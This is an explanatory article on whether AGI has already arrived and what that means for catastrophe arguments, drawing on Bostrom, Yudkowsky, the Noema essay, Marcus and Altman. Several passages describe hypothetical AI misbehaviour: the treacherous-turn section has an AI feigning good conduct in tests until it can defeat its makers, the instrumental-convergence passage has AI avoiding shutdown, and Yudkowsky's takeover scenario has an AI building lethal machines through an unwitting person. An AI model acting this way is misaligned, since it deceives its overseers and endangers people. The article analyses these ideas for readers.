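# Claims that AGI has already arrived, and what they mean for arguments about AI catastrophe

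## What AGI meant, and what the catastrophe arguments assumed, before 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do many kinds of mental work, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. Researchers have never agreed on how many kinds of work it must do, how well, or with how little supervision. Since 2023, some researchers, economists and executives have said that existing AI is already AGI, or that AGI will arrive and hardly anyone will notice. They mostly mean large language models, which developers train to predict text and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Other writers had argued for years before 2023 that AGI could kill everyone.

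If one person says that AGI is here and life goes on, and another says that AGI could end humanity, both may be right, because they may mean different things by "AGI". This doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because several of the people who worry about catastrophe also believed that the milder kind of AI would quickly lead to the dangerous kind. Whether an "uneventful arrival", in which AI that people call AGI comes into use and no catastrophe follows, counts against them depends on what they had claimed, most of which they published before 2023.

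### Three definitions

The term AGI goes back at least to Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft conference paper about how such AI would worsen arms races. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, which could learn about the world in general, reason about what they had learned, and replace a person at more or less any point in an industrial or military operation, such as managing a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious. He cared about whether they could replace people because a state whose factories and armies need no people can expand them without relying on workers or soldiers who need rest or might object. Most of the danger in his paper comes from governments using such machines against each other. He mentions the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control, but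 it isn't his main concern.

The term did not catch on when it was first used in 1997. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term, credits the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg with coining it in 2002, which is five years after its first use but about when it began to spread. Goertzel wanted a title for a book and a shared name for the work of researchers who were tired of "narrow" AI that does one thing. His definition, by his own account a loose one, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied problems in varied settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was created. It doesn't mention human performance. A machine with the breadth and independence of a ten-year-old, and no more skill than one, might meet Goertzel's definition but would certainly not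 meet Gubrud's.

Other researchers then narrowed the idea in different ways. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They left out self-understanding because a machine might get results without humanlike mental processes. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson preferred the term "human-level AI" and proposed an "employment test" based on the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

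In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This was close to Nilsson's test but set a higher bar. A system would have to work with little supervision and outperform people, where Nilsson had asked only for acceptable work. It would also have to do this across most paid work, which on a plain reading includes manual jobs such as plumbing. OpenAI expected AI to have a broad effect on society before AGI, so under its definition a large economic effect would not show that AGI had arrived. It also assumed that people could tell when AGI was close, because it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close first, for instance one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

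Even OpenAI used more than one definition of AGI. By April 2024, its website also carried a shorter one, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and left out the longer definition's references to autonomy and paid work.

### A weak sense, a strong sense, and superintelligence

Distinguishing two senses of AGI makes much of the later dispute easier to follow. In the weak sense, AGI is AI that performs competently on a wide range of mental tasks, including many its developers did not specifically train it for. In the strong sense, it is AI that can plan and act on its own well enough to do without people, or to prevail against them. A program that answers exam questions in law and chemistry, writes working code and translates Swedish, but does nothing until somebody types a request, is AGI only in the weak sense.

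Gubrud and OpenAI both described the strong sense, or at least the part about not needing people. Goertzel's definition falls somewhere between the strong and weak senses, since it requires autonomy but doesn't specify a level of skill. None of the three definitions matches the weak sense, which became more common only after researchers began scoring breadth separately from skill in 2023.

An AI could also meet one half of the strong sense without the other. It might be able to run a mine with no human staff but still lose a fight with the mine's owners, who control the electricity. For their purposes, Gubrud and OpenAI needed only the ability to do the work, whereas the catastrophe arguments depend on the ability to win such a fight.

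Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The usual source for the definition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Letter from Utopia*, Fitch's interview with him, gives his definition as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field that matters. A workforce of AI systems, each about as good as an ordinary employee, could meet or nearly meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and still fall well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

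### The catastrophe argument

A catastrophe argument is an argument that sufficiently capable AI would, by default, kill or permanently disempower humanity. Bostrom gave the fullest early version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the bluntest version in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect such a catastrophe. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list with a new introduction. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments differ in many ways but share the following basic structure.

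1. People will build AI systems that surpass people at planning, persuasion and research. The capability here is superhuman skill in the fields that matter for getting one's way. Being passable at everything is not enough.
2. By default, the aims of those systems will differ from ours. This takes a system that has aims in some robust sense, and that can pursue them through changing circumstances.
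3. Those systems could prevail if people resisted. This takes AGI in the strong sense, on its more demanding half. Bostrom assumes superintelligence.

If all three hold, and nobody finds a way round the second, the default outcome is catastrophe.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky relies partly on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason for AI to stop at human level in other domains either. The example is weaker evidence of how quickly AI would surpass people elsewhere, because a program gets a clear result at the end of every game of Go but not in persuasion or most research.

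Bostrom and Yudkowsky devote most of their argument to the second premise. Both start from what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By itself, this shows only that a highly intelligent machine with alien aims is possible. To argue that such a machine is likely, Yudkowsky adds a claim about alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. He argues that training rewards outward behaviour and gives developers no reliable control over the goals a system develops internally. His main evidence is that human evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet produced people who invented contraception. Readers who think engineers have far better control over training than natural selection had over us will reject this step.

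The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things. Humans depend on many of those resources, and in Bostrom's account their bodies also contain some of them. Premise 2 therefore assumes a system with considerable foresight. A weak system can easily have aims that nobody intended, but this usually leads only to a bad answer.

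On the third premise, Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, points out that people keep lions in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster. Alexander also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous designer of Bitcoin, who started with a post on an internet forum and made a fortune of billions, as a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer could do with an internet connection. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that orders custom proteins by email, gets an unwitting person to mix them, and so builds microscopic machines that kill everyone at once.

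Sun doubts this step, though she holds the view weakly. She points out that markets and institutions already keep very clever, powerful and rich people from taking over and killing everyone else. Alexander would probably answer that these institutions developed to restrain rivals of roughly equal intelligence, and that a superintelligence would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot. The disagreement depends partly on how much intelligence alone can achieve, and no one has direct observations that would settle that question.

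A system can be AGI in the weak sense without meeting any of the three premises. It need only be competent, while the first premise requires superiority. It also needs no lasting aims and may have no power to act. In 2022, Yudkowsky explicitly allowed for AI that was useful and harmless. He argued that nobody can "build a very weak system", harmless because it is weak, and then declare victory, since somebody else will later build a stronger one.

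### One word for both

He did, however, call the dangerous system AGI, as did many people around him. Sun recounts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky endorsed the word in a 2011 paper as the emerging term for "real" AI, and Yudkowsky later used it in his title. The later edition opens with the sentence "AGI is a lethally dangerous technology." Further down, he speaks of "powerful AGI" and "smarter-than-human AGI", and he defines the dangerous level by what a system can do, for example break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. A careful reader can work out from these later passages, though not from the title or first line, that he doesn't mean a chatbot with broad knowledge.

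In 2014, Bostrom distinguished "high-level machine intelligence", AI that could do most jobs at least as well as an average worker, from superintelligence. He placed the greatest risks after superintelligence arrived. METR's *AGI*, a later overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "AGI" for another level, expert performance at the vast majority of non-physical work, including complicated projects that last for months.

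Because people use "AGI" in different senses, it is easy to equivocate, or let a word change its meaning between one premise and the next. For example, a doctor warns a patient that drinking will ruin his liver. The patient drinks eight cups of tea a day for ten years, learns that his liver is healthy, and concludes that the doctor was wrong. His premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the doctor was talking about alcohol.

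One argument is that AGI was supposed to be catastrophic, AGI is here, and there has been no catastrophe, so the warnings were mistaken. The conclusion doesn't follow if "AGI" has the strong sense in the first claim and the weak sense in the second. The same confusion can also cause needless alarm. Someone who has read that AGI will kill everyone, and then hears a chief executive announce AGI, has no reason to panic at the announcement if the executive means the weak sense. Still, it is understandable to take the word at face value, given how the people issuing the warnings used it.

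### The bridging premise

A more credible version of the argument depends on a further claim that many of the same authors made, that superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI. If that is right, superintelligence should appear soon after the weaker kind of AGI. If it doesn't, someone's prediction has failed, regardless of the ambiguity in the term "AGI". This further claim is the main reason the arrival of weaker AGI could bear on the catastrophe argument.

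The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough at design, people can set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" will follow, he wrote, that ends either in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his better-known statement from 1965, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones. It would be the last invention people ever need to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

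Good's argument that machines will improve themselves starts from a very capable machine. His 1965 machine is already superintelligent, and even the 1959 one has to be good at designing its own successors. Later authors started from less capable machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that human-level machine intelligence is very likely to come, "And shortly thereafter, superintelligence." In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) expected a messy series of small improvements to blur the line between narrow AI and AGI, but he also reported that many experts think machines which cross that line will be able to launch accelerating cycles of self-improvement. That view starts the process at AGI itself and leaves unspecified whether the AGI is any good at AI research.

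Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its length matters a great deal to the catastrophe arguments. Alexander describes three speeds. In a slow takeoff, AI takes fifty years to go from being as clever as the average person to being as clever as Einstein. In a moderate takeoff, that step takes a year, and superintelligence comes about five years later. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human level to above it in days or weeks.

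His case for the fast version includes a small calculation. Suppose an AI makes forty breakthroughs a year in AI research, so that the first takes about nine days, and suppose each breakthrough cuts the wait for the next by a tenth. The waits then add up to

9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days.

Any number of breakthroughs would fit inside three months, and near the end they would come faster than one a second. Alexander adds that the process would stop at some physical limit. The result depends on that tenth staying constant. If each breakthrough also takes a ninth more work than the last, the two effects cancel, the wait stays at nine days, and there is no explosion. Sun suspects something similar. AI research needs collaboration, time and physical resources as well as code, and thinking faster does not automatically provide more of those.

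Experts generally did not expect a fast takeoff. The AI researchers whom Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed for a study published in 2016 put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI at 75%. If human-level AI arrived and a year passed without superintelligence, that would count against a prediction of takeoff within weeks and slightly against a prediction of five or six years, but not against what most of those researchers expected. It would count against a prediction only if the AI that arrived was the kind the forecaster had taken as the starting point. For Bostrom, that was AI that can do most people's jobs, and for Good, it was AI that can design its successor.

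An uneventful arrival could therefore be strong evidence against a particular belief about takeoff speed without weakening the three numbered premises. As Alexander says, a slow takeoff might still make catastrophe less likely, because people would have more time to find and fix problems. That is a reason to hope the second premise is false, but only if the problems become apparent in time.

### The treacherous turn

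In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom describes how the obvious check on an advanced AI, testing it somewhere safe before release, could fail. In his story, driverless vehicles and military robots cause some accidents, and better versions cause fewer. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer, while those who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Researchers then build a general system, see it behave better in its enclosure as it becomes more capable, and release it, after which it destroys them.

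Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for a scenario in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. In the simplest case, the good behaviour is a strategy. A system that has aims people would oppose, and that understands its position, does best by cooperating until people can no longer resist effectively, so friendly and unfriendly systems behave alike in tests.

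Bostrom's other case does not require the AI to deceive anyone at the start. The AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way to do that is to be helpful and pleasant and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Its goal is the same as before, but it now has an option it lacked during earlier tests, so those tests could not have shown what it would do.

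If a safe system and a dangerous one that is waiting to act would both behave well, then no amount of good behaviour can rule out the danger, and a sceptic may fairly ask what observation could. The idea even allows that some existing AI is already waiting. Bostrom does not say in the excerpt how much a long record of good conduct ought to lower one's estimate of the risk, though it would be odd if it did not lower it at all.

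The strategic version has conditions that people can check, at least in principle. To hide its aims, a system must have aims that persist, foresee that revealing them would have bad consequences for it, and keep hiding them under inspection. If a system can't do those things, its good behaviour is genuine, but it is an open question how much of that behaviour would carry over to a successor that can. Yudkowsky thought little of it would. He argued that some problems first arise when a system really has the option of defeating its makers, and that until then developers can only simulate that situation in the laboratory and train against the simulations.

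## 2023: the first claims that language models are already AGI

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. Within weeks a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The team had spent six months with an early version of GPT-4 while helping to build it into the Bing search engine, and concluded that the model could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI system.

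The tests ranged over mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, according to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023). In one, the team asked GPT-4 to arrange a dinner for a night when everyone was free. It looked up the user's calendar, emailed the guests, booked the dinner and reported back. Bubeck put less trust in standard benchmarks, he told Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), because GPT-4 might have been trained on them. Google had hidden a code in one large set of test questions so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. So his team made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online. He was won over when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude, but it had a horn, a tail and legs in the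 right places.

That is decent evidence that GPT-4 could do more than look things up, but weaker evidence of how reliably it could do so. Outsiders could not rerun the tests, because the team had used a version that predated the final training for public release. Microsoft also had a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, as BigDATAwire pointed out, so it stood to gain from such a claim.

Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 produced its answers word by word and did not plan ahead. He would give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and ask which single digit to change to reach some other total. (To get 615, for instance, change 21 to 22.) A person would try a few digits and check the results, but GPT-4 named one more or less at random, and when its answer was wrong, it produced a justification for it. It also invented facts, such as the wrong gate for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport.

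He accepted the interviewer's phrase "lowercase" AGI for what he had seen, and gave two reasons for not calling it AGI in capital letters. GPT-4 remembered nothing from one session to the next, and nobody could easily teach it anything that lasted. He also noted that it had no motivation of its own, but he considered whether that mattered for general intelligence a philosophical question. Motivation matters a good deal for the catastrophe arguments, which require a system with persistent aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI".

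Bubeck thought the clearest line GPT-4 had not crossed was discovering something new, such as a proof of a theorem that no human could prove. He wondered how people would react if a "GPT-5" proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a form that computers could check but nobody could follow. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The 2023 arguments were about the abilities and failures of models that are now out of date.

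### "Already here"

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there, published the essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in the magazine Noema. Unlike Bubeck, they mostly did not hedge their claim that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, the best-known language models of the day, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI.

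They start from what narrow AI is. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments for them, and did nothing else. IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. A program that learns twenty tasks is still narrow, on their account, if engineers picked all twenty in advance. Language models differ from such programs in five ways:

- They cover any topic that people have written about online.
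- They perform many tasks, among them summarising, translating, telling stories and answering customers.
- They work with images as well as text, and some also handle sound or the signals from a robot's sensors.
- They converse in dozens of languages, and can translate between two languages even when their training data contain no translations from one to the other.
- They take instructions for tasks that are new to them.

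The argument depends mostly on the last of these. Researchers call it in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the user's request, which may include a few worked examples or only a description, and not from its training. The essay describes "equiantonyms", for instance, as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and a model that has understood the description might offer "give" and "take". If a model can do this, its range extends beyond the tasks its developers foresaw to whatever somebody can describe, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig take that to be what "general" means.

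A model that can attempt any task someone describes may not perform it competently. Bubeck had also seen GPT-4 learn from instructions. He could invent a software tool, explain it, and watch the model use it correctly, but the next day he had to explain it again. Bubeck, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig largely agreed about what the models did, but Bubeck counted the lack of lasting memory as one of the missing pieces of AGI, while the other two counted the ability to learn from instructions as the main achievement.

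They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and awkward to use, but its users could program it with loops and conditional steps, which its predecessors lacked. Every later computer improved on something ENIAC already had. They wrote that people will similarly look back on the models of 2023 as the first true AGI, despite their faults.

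The ENIAC analogy shows that a first example can be a poor one, but it is less helpful on whether the 2023 models were AGI at all. ENIAC could run a correct program correctly as long as its parts worked, while a language model in good working order could still get a sum wrong or make up a court case. The analogy was meant to settle the question, but it doesn't show whether such errors are flaws in an early AGI, like slowness in an early computer, or signs that the models weren't AGI.

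Agüera y Arcas and Norvig then give four reasons why others are reluctant to agree. The first, which they call healthy, is doubt about the tests. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, but a model may have trained on that type of question. They concede that models that pass are not qualified lawyers. They also warn that people easily mistake fluency for intelligence.

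Their second reason is loyalty to rival theories, chiefly the view that real reasoning needs explicit symbols and logical rules. They reply that if a system passes a well-made test, it doesn't matter how it was built, and if the test is too easy, critics should improve it. The third is a wish to keep something special for humans or living things, which often takes the form of insisting that an AGI must be conscious. They say that nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and that knowing whether a machine is conscious would not change how well it does anything. The last is economic. As wealth goes increasingly to the rich, people have reason to fear what AGI will do to their work, and some express that fear by denying that AGI exists.

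Only the doubt about tests and part of the dispute over theories bear on whether the claim is true. The rest is an explanation of why people reject it. That explanation may be right about some of them, but someone who dreads losing her job to a machine can still be right that the machine can't do the job yet.

### Danger in the Noema essay

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say little about catastrophe. They write that fixing every flaw in the models, including those people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which they call "a whole other project". So they claim AGI only in the weak sense and treat the superintelligence that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had warned about as not yet built.

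They also doubt that superhuman abilities could "emerge" suddenly and mysteriously as models grow. They rely on work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who traced some apparent leaps in ability to how researchers score answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, so it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%. Researchers who count only fully correct answers could therefore see a sudden leap, even though scoring each digit would show steady progress.

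This is a good reason to distrust stories about abilities that appear from nowhere. It is less reassuring about danger, because many dangerous tasks, like multi-digit answers, succeed only if every part is right. If a plan has fifty steps and fails when any step fails, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about once in two hundred attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in about three attempts out of five. Measuring the single steps would give developers valuable warning of that jump, but people who watched only for completed plans would be surprised. I. J. Good's "explosion" depended on machines that design better machines, not on mysterious emergence, and that process could be fast even if every ability grew smoothly with the size of the model.

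The essay ends by saying that AGI "poses significant risks" and that people should discuss who benefits and who gets hurt, which is hard to do while denying that AGI exists. It does not argue that AGI's arrival without disaster makes catastrophe unlikely. That would have been a strange argument in October 2023, when GPT-4 had been public for only seven months.

Agüera y Arcas did think extinction unlikely, for other reasons. In mid-2023, he and three academics, including Richards, wrote in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction by a rogue superintelligence was "extremely unlikely", though possible. They pointed out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to keep humanity going. To do without people, it would need a fully automated economy, from mining to chip factories, and people would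 have a chance to intervene at each big step towards one.

These objections are to the third premise of the catastrophe argument, that the machines could prevail, and they apply whether or not anyone calls a chatbot AGI. Richards and colleagues say themselves that their point about dependence holds only "for now". It also offers little reassurance against Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a system that needs people until factories can run themselves has good reason to behave well until then. Their better defence is the checkpoints, which work if people are willing to stop an economy from automating while the AI is behaving well and making money.

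### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis answered the Noema essay within about a week. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". His objections concern both what AGI means and what the models could do.

Whether the goalposts have moved depends on how AGI is defined. A year earlier, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus had described AGI as a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed a person's. He reports that Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, was happy with that wording. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig kept the requirement of generality but dropped reliability, and Marcus says Legg agreed that they had lowered the standard. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist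 Alex Hanna also complained of moving goalposts that month, in an episode of their podcast titled *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Bender and Hanna, 2023).

The charge of moving the goalposts is fair if AGI originally meant what Marcus says it did. But several people had defined the term, and when a term is this unsettled, somebody has nearly always changed the definition. Ben Goertzel's definition set no bar for skill, though it did require self-understanding and autonomy, which nobody had shown in GPT-4. Legg's did not satisfy Marcus for long. When Legg said that by AGI he meant better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do, Marcus, in *no virginia agi is not imminent*, accused him too of moving the goalposts.

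Marcus also argues that being useful for many purposes is not the same as being intelligent. People use graphics chips designed for video games to mine cryptocurrency, but nobody calls the chips AGI. His argument works rather well against the example of ENIAC, which was general-purpose but not intelligent. It works less well against in-context learning, because somebody has to write a new program before a graphics chip can mine bitcoin, while a language model can take on a new task from a sentence of plain English.

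Marcus's factual objections were stronger in 2023 but have become outdated faster. He wrote that the models of the day could not reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers, follow the rules of chess or write a biography without inventing things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would not have denied much of this, since they admitted in their first paragraph that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented citations. Yet they also wrote that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, that anyone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that has a measurable result. Multiplication meets all three conditions, so Marcus was plainly right on this point, and the arithmetic mistakes they admitted support him.

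He argued less convincingly that if language models really were AGI, everybody would use them for everything. People who can multiply still use calculators, because they are quicker and take less effort. His guess that AGI was probably "at least a few paradigm shifts away" is harder to judge, because it depends on how one defines AGI and a paradigm shift.

Once models could multiply, only the argument about reliability remained. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the evidence was clear. Marcus objected again, this time with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which held that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. This was the definitional half of Marcus's 2023 reply, and no benchmark result alone could refute it.

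In March 2023, Marcus wrote in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that language models had little to do with AGI but were dangerous anyway. He worried about mediocre, unreliable AI that is widely used and that companies connect to other software. He thought power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world. That June, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that he was not much concerned about literal extinction for the time being. Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had arrived and Marcus thought it hadn't, but neither expected it to kill everyone soon, so we can infer almost nothing about how dangerous they thought AI was from whether they called it AGI.

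### Levels of AGI

In November 2023 a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with a grid. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that some covered breadth but ignored skill. They agreed with the Noema essay that generality is crucial, but said that a model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough across the range of things it can do.

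Their grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and a row for each level of performance.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | none | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
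| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess engine | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. To count as competent at writing English, a program has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

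Morris and colleagues put a calculator in the bottom row of the narrow column because they do not count it as AI, even though it multiplies better than any human. Stockfish is in the top row of that column because it beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. In 2023, ChatGPT could write a short essay or simple code about as well as a typical skilled adult, which is the competent level, but it was still at the emerging level in mathematics and in tasks that required factual accuracy. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated "emerging AGI", four rows below Stockfish, although it had far more influence on the world.

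Morris and colleagues don't specify how many tasks count as "most", though they expect the share to be very high but short of 100%. They don't supply the test either. A system's level can therefore depend on where the threshold is set. If the bar were 90 tasks in 100, a chatbot that matched the typical skilled adult on 85 of them would still be emerging AGI. If it were 80, the same chatbot would be competent AGI, the level that they say best fits many older definitions and may bring rapid social change. They put the Noema essay's definition at the emerging level and OpenAI's, about outperforming people at most paid work, at the exceptional level, three levels higher. Agüera y Arcas could therefore say that AGI was here while OpenAI said it was still building it, without contradiction. He still held his view in 2026, when he said "We already have AGI" in the Hindustan Times interview *Google's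 Blaise Aguera y Arcas*.

Morris and colleagues also count a system as AGI if it could do the tasks, even if no one uses it, since law, ethics or caution might keep it in the laboratory. By that standard, AGI could arrive and have no effects, good or bad, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it is.

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy on a separate scale. At the lower levels, people use AI as a tool, for example to check grammar, or as a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising documents. At the higher levels, AI is a collaborator, then an expert that leads the work while people give guidance, and finally an agent that acts by itself. Greater ability makes the higher levels workable, but people still choose the level and may keep a very capable system at a low one. The risks they list include misplaced trust and targeted manipulation for a consultant, mass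 job loss for an expert, and misalignment and concentration of power for an agent.

"Levels of AGI" predicts that extreme risks will appear mostly at the exceptional and superhuman levels, where an AI might deceive its operators in pursuit of a goal they had specified badly. Below the expert level, it predicts that most harm will come from people misusing AI. If these predictions are right, the lack of a catastrophe in 2023, when emerging AGI was used mostly as a consultant, is unsurprising whether or not the arguments for catastrophe are sound.

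This could be too reassuring in two ways. First, a rating based on most tasks hides exceptional ability in a few. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. Such a system could be rated emerging and still be dangerous. Second, their table pairs full agents with exceptional AGI because they expect agents to work well at that level, but a company can hand over control before the AI is good enough. By March 2023, Marcus noted, a start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate more or less any software.

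## 2023 to 2025: Altman's remarks that AGI will matter less than expected

In the two years after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly said that AGI would change the world less than people expected. He first suggested at the end of 2025 that AGI had already arrived. He did not say in any of these remarks that more advanced AI would be safe.

In February 2023, Altman wrote in the OpenAI post "Planning for AGI and beyond" that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". That May, he urged the US Senate to regulate AI and warned that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*.

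By November 2023 Altman was dismissing the term AGI. In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he didn't think anybody agreed any more on what it meant. He said AGI might come in the "reasonably close-ish future", but would change the world and people's jobs "much less than we all think". VentureBeat noted that his tone had become much softer. In another conversation at Davos he predicted that "the world will freak out for two weeks" and that people would then go back to what they had been doing. He expected OpenAI to release a much better model every year, and AGI to be one more in the series.

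He gave a fuller version on a podcast for investors, which 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024) dates to 4 November. In five years, he said, people would remark that "the AGI moment came and went". Technology would be improving at an "unbelievably rapid rate" by then, but society would have changed "surprisingly little", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. He still expected radical change in the long run. He cited the Turing test as a precedent, which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. He said that five years earlier people would have denied that computers were going to pass it, and that when computers did, not much happened.

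The passing of the Turing test is a weak precedent for AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it. A machine can pass the test by holding a convincing conversation, and few jobs consist of that alone. It would be far more surprising if a machine that did most paid work better than people had little effect.

### The DealBook interview

In December 2024, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". According to Alex Heath's report in The Verge, Altman then said that many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He said the world would mostly go on as before, though growing faster, and there would be "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

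So Altman kept the safety concerns but moved them to a later stage. His gravest warning in February 2023 had already been about "superintelligent AGI", but in the same post he had also written of "serious risk" from AGI itself. He now attached the danger only to superintelligence. This change brought him closer to Nick Bostrom, who ten years earlier had placed the greatest risks after the arrival of superintelligence.

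At DealBook in December 2024, Altman predicted that AGI would arrive uneventfully and that a long stretch would separate it from superintelligence. For someone who believed him, an uneventful arrival would not have been evidence about whether superintelligence was dangerous. His prediction did contradict the forecast of a takeoff within days or weeks. He didn't say at DealBook how long the stretch would be, but he had written earlier that year that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

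In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports. OpenAI had by then divided progress into five levels, and he said that for each level, some people would call it AGI. The same month he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Rumours then spread online that the company had secretly built it. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his denial: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it."

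### "The Gentle Singularity"

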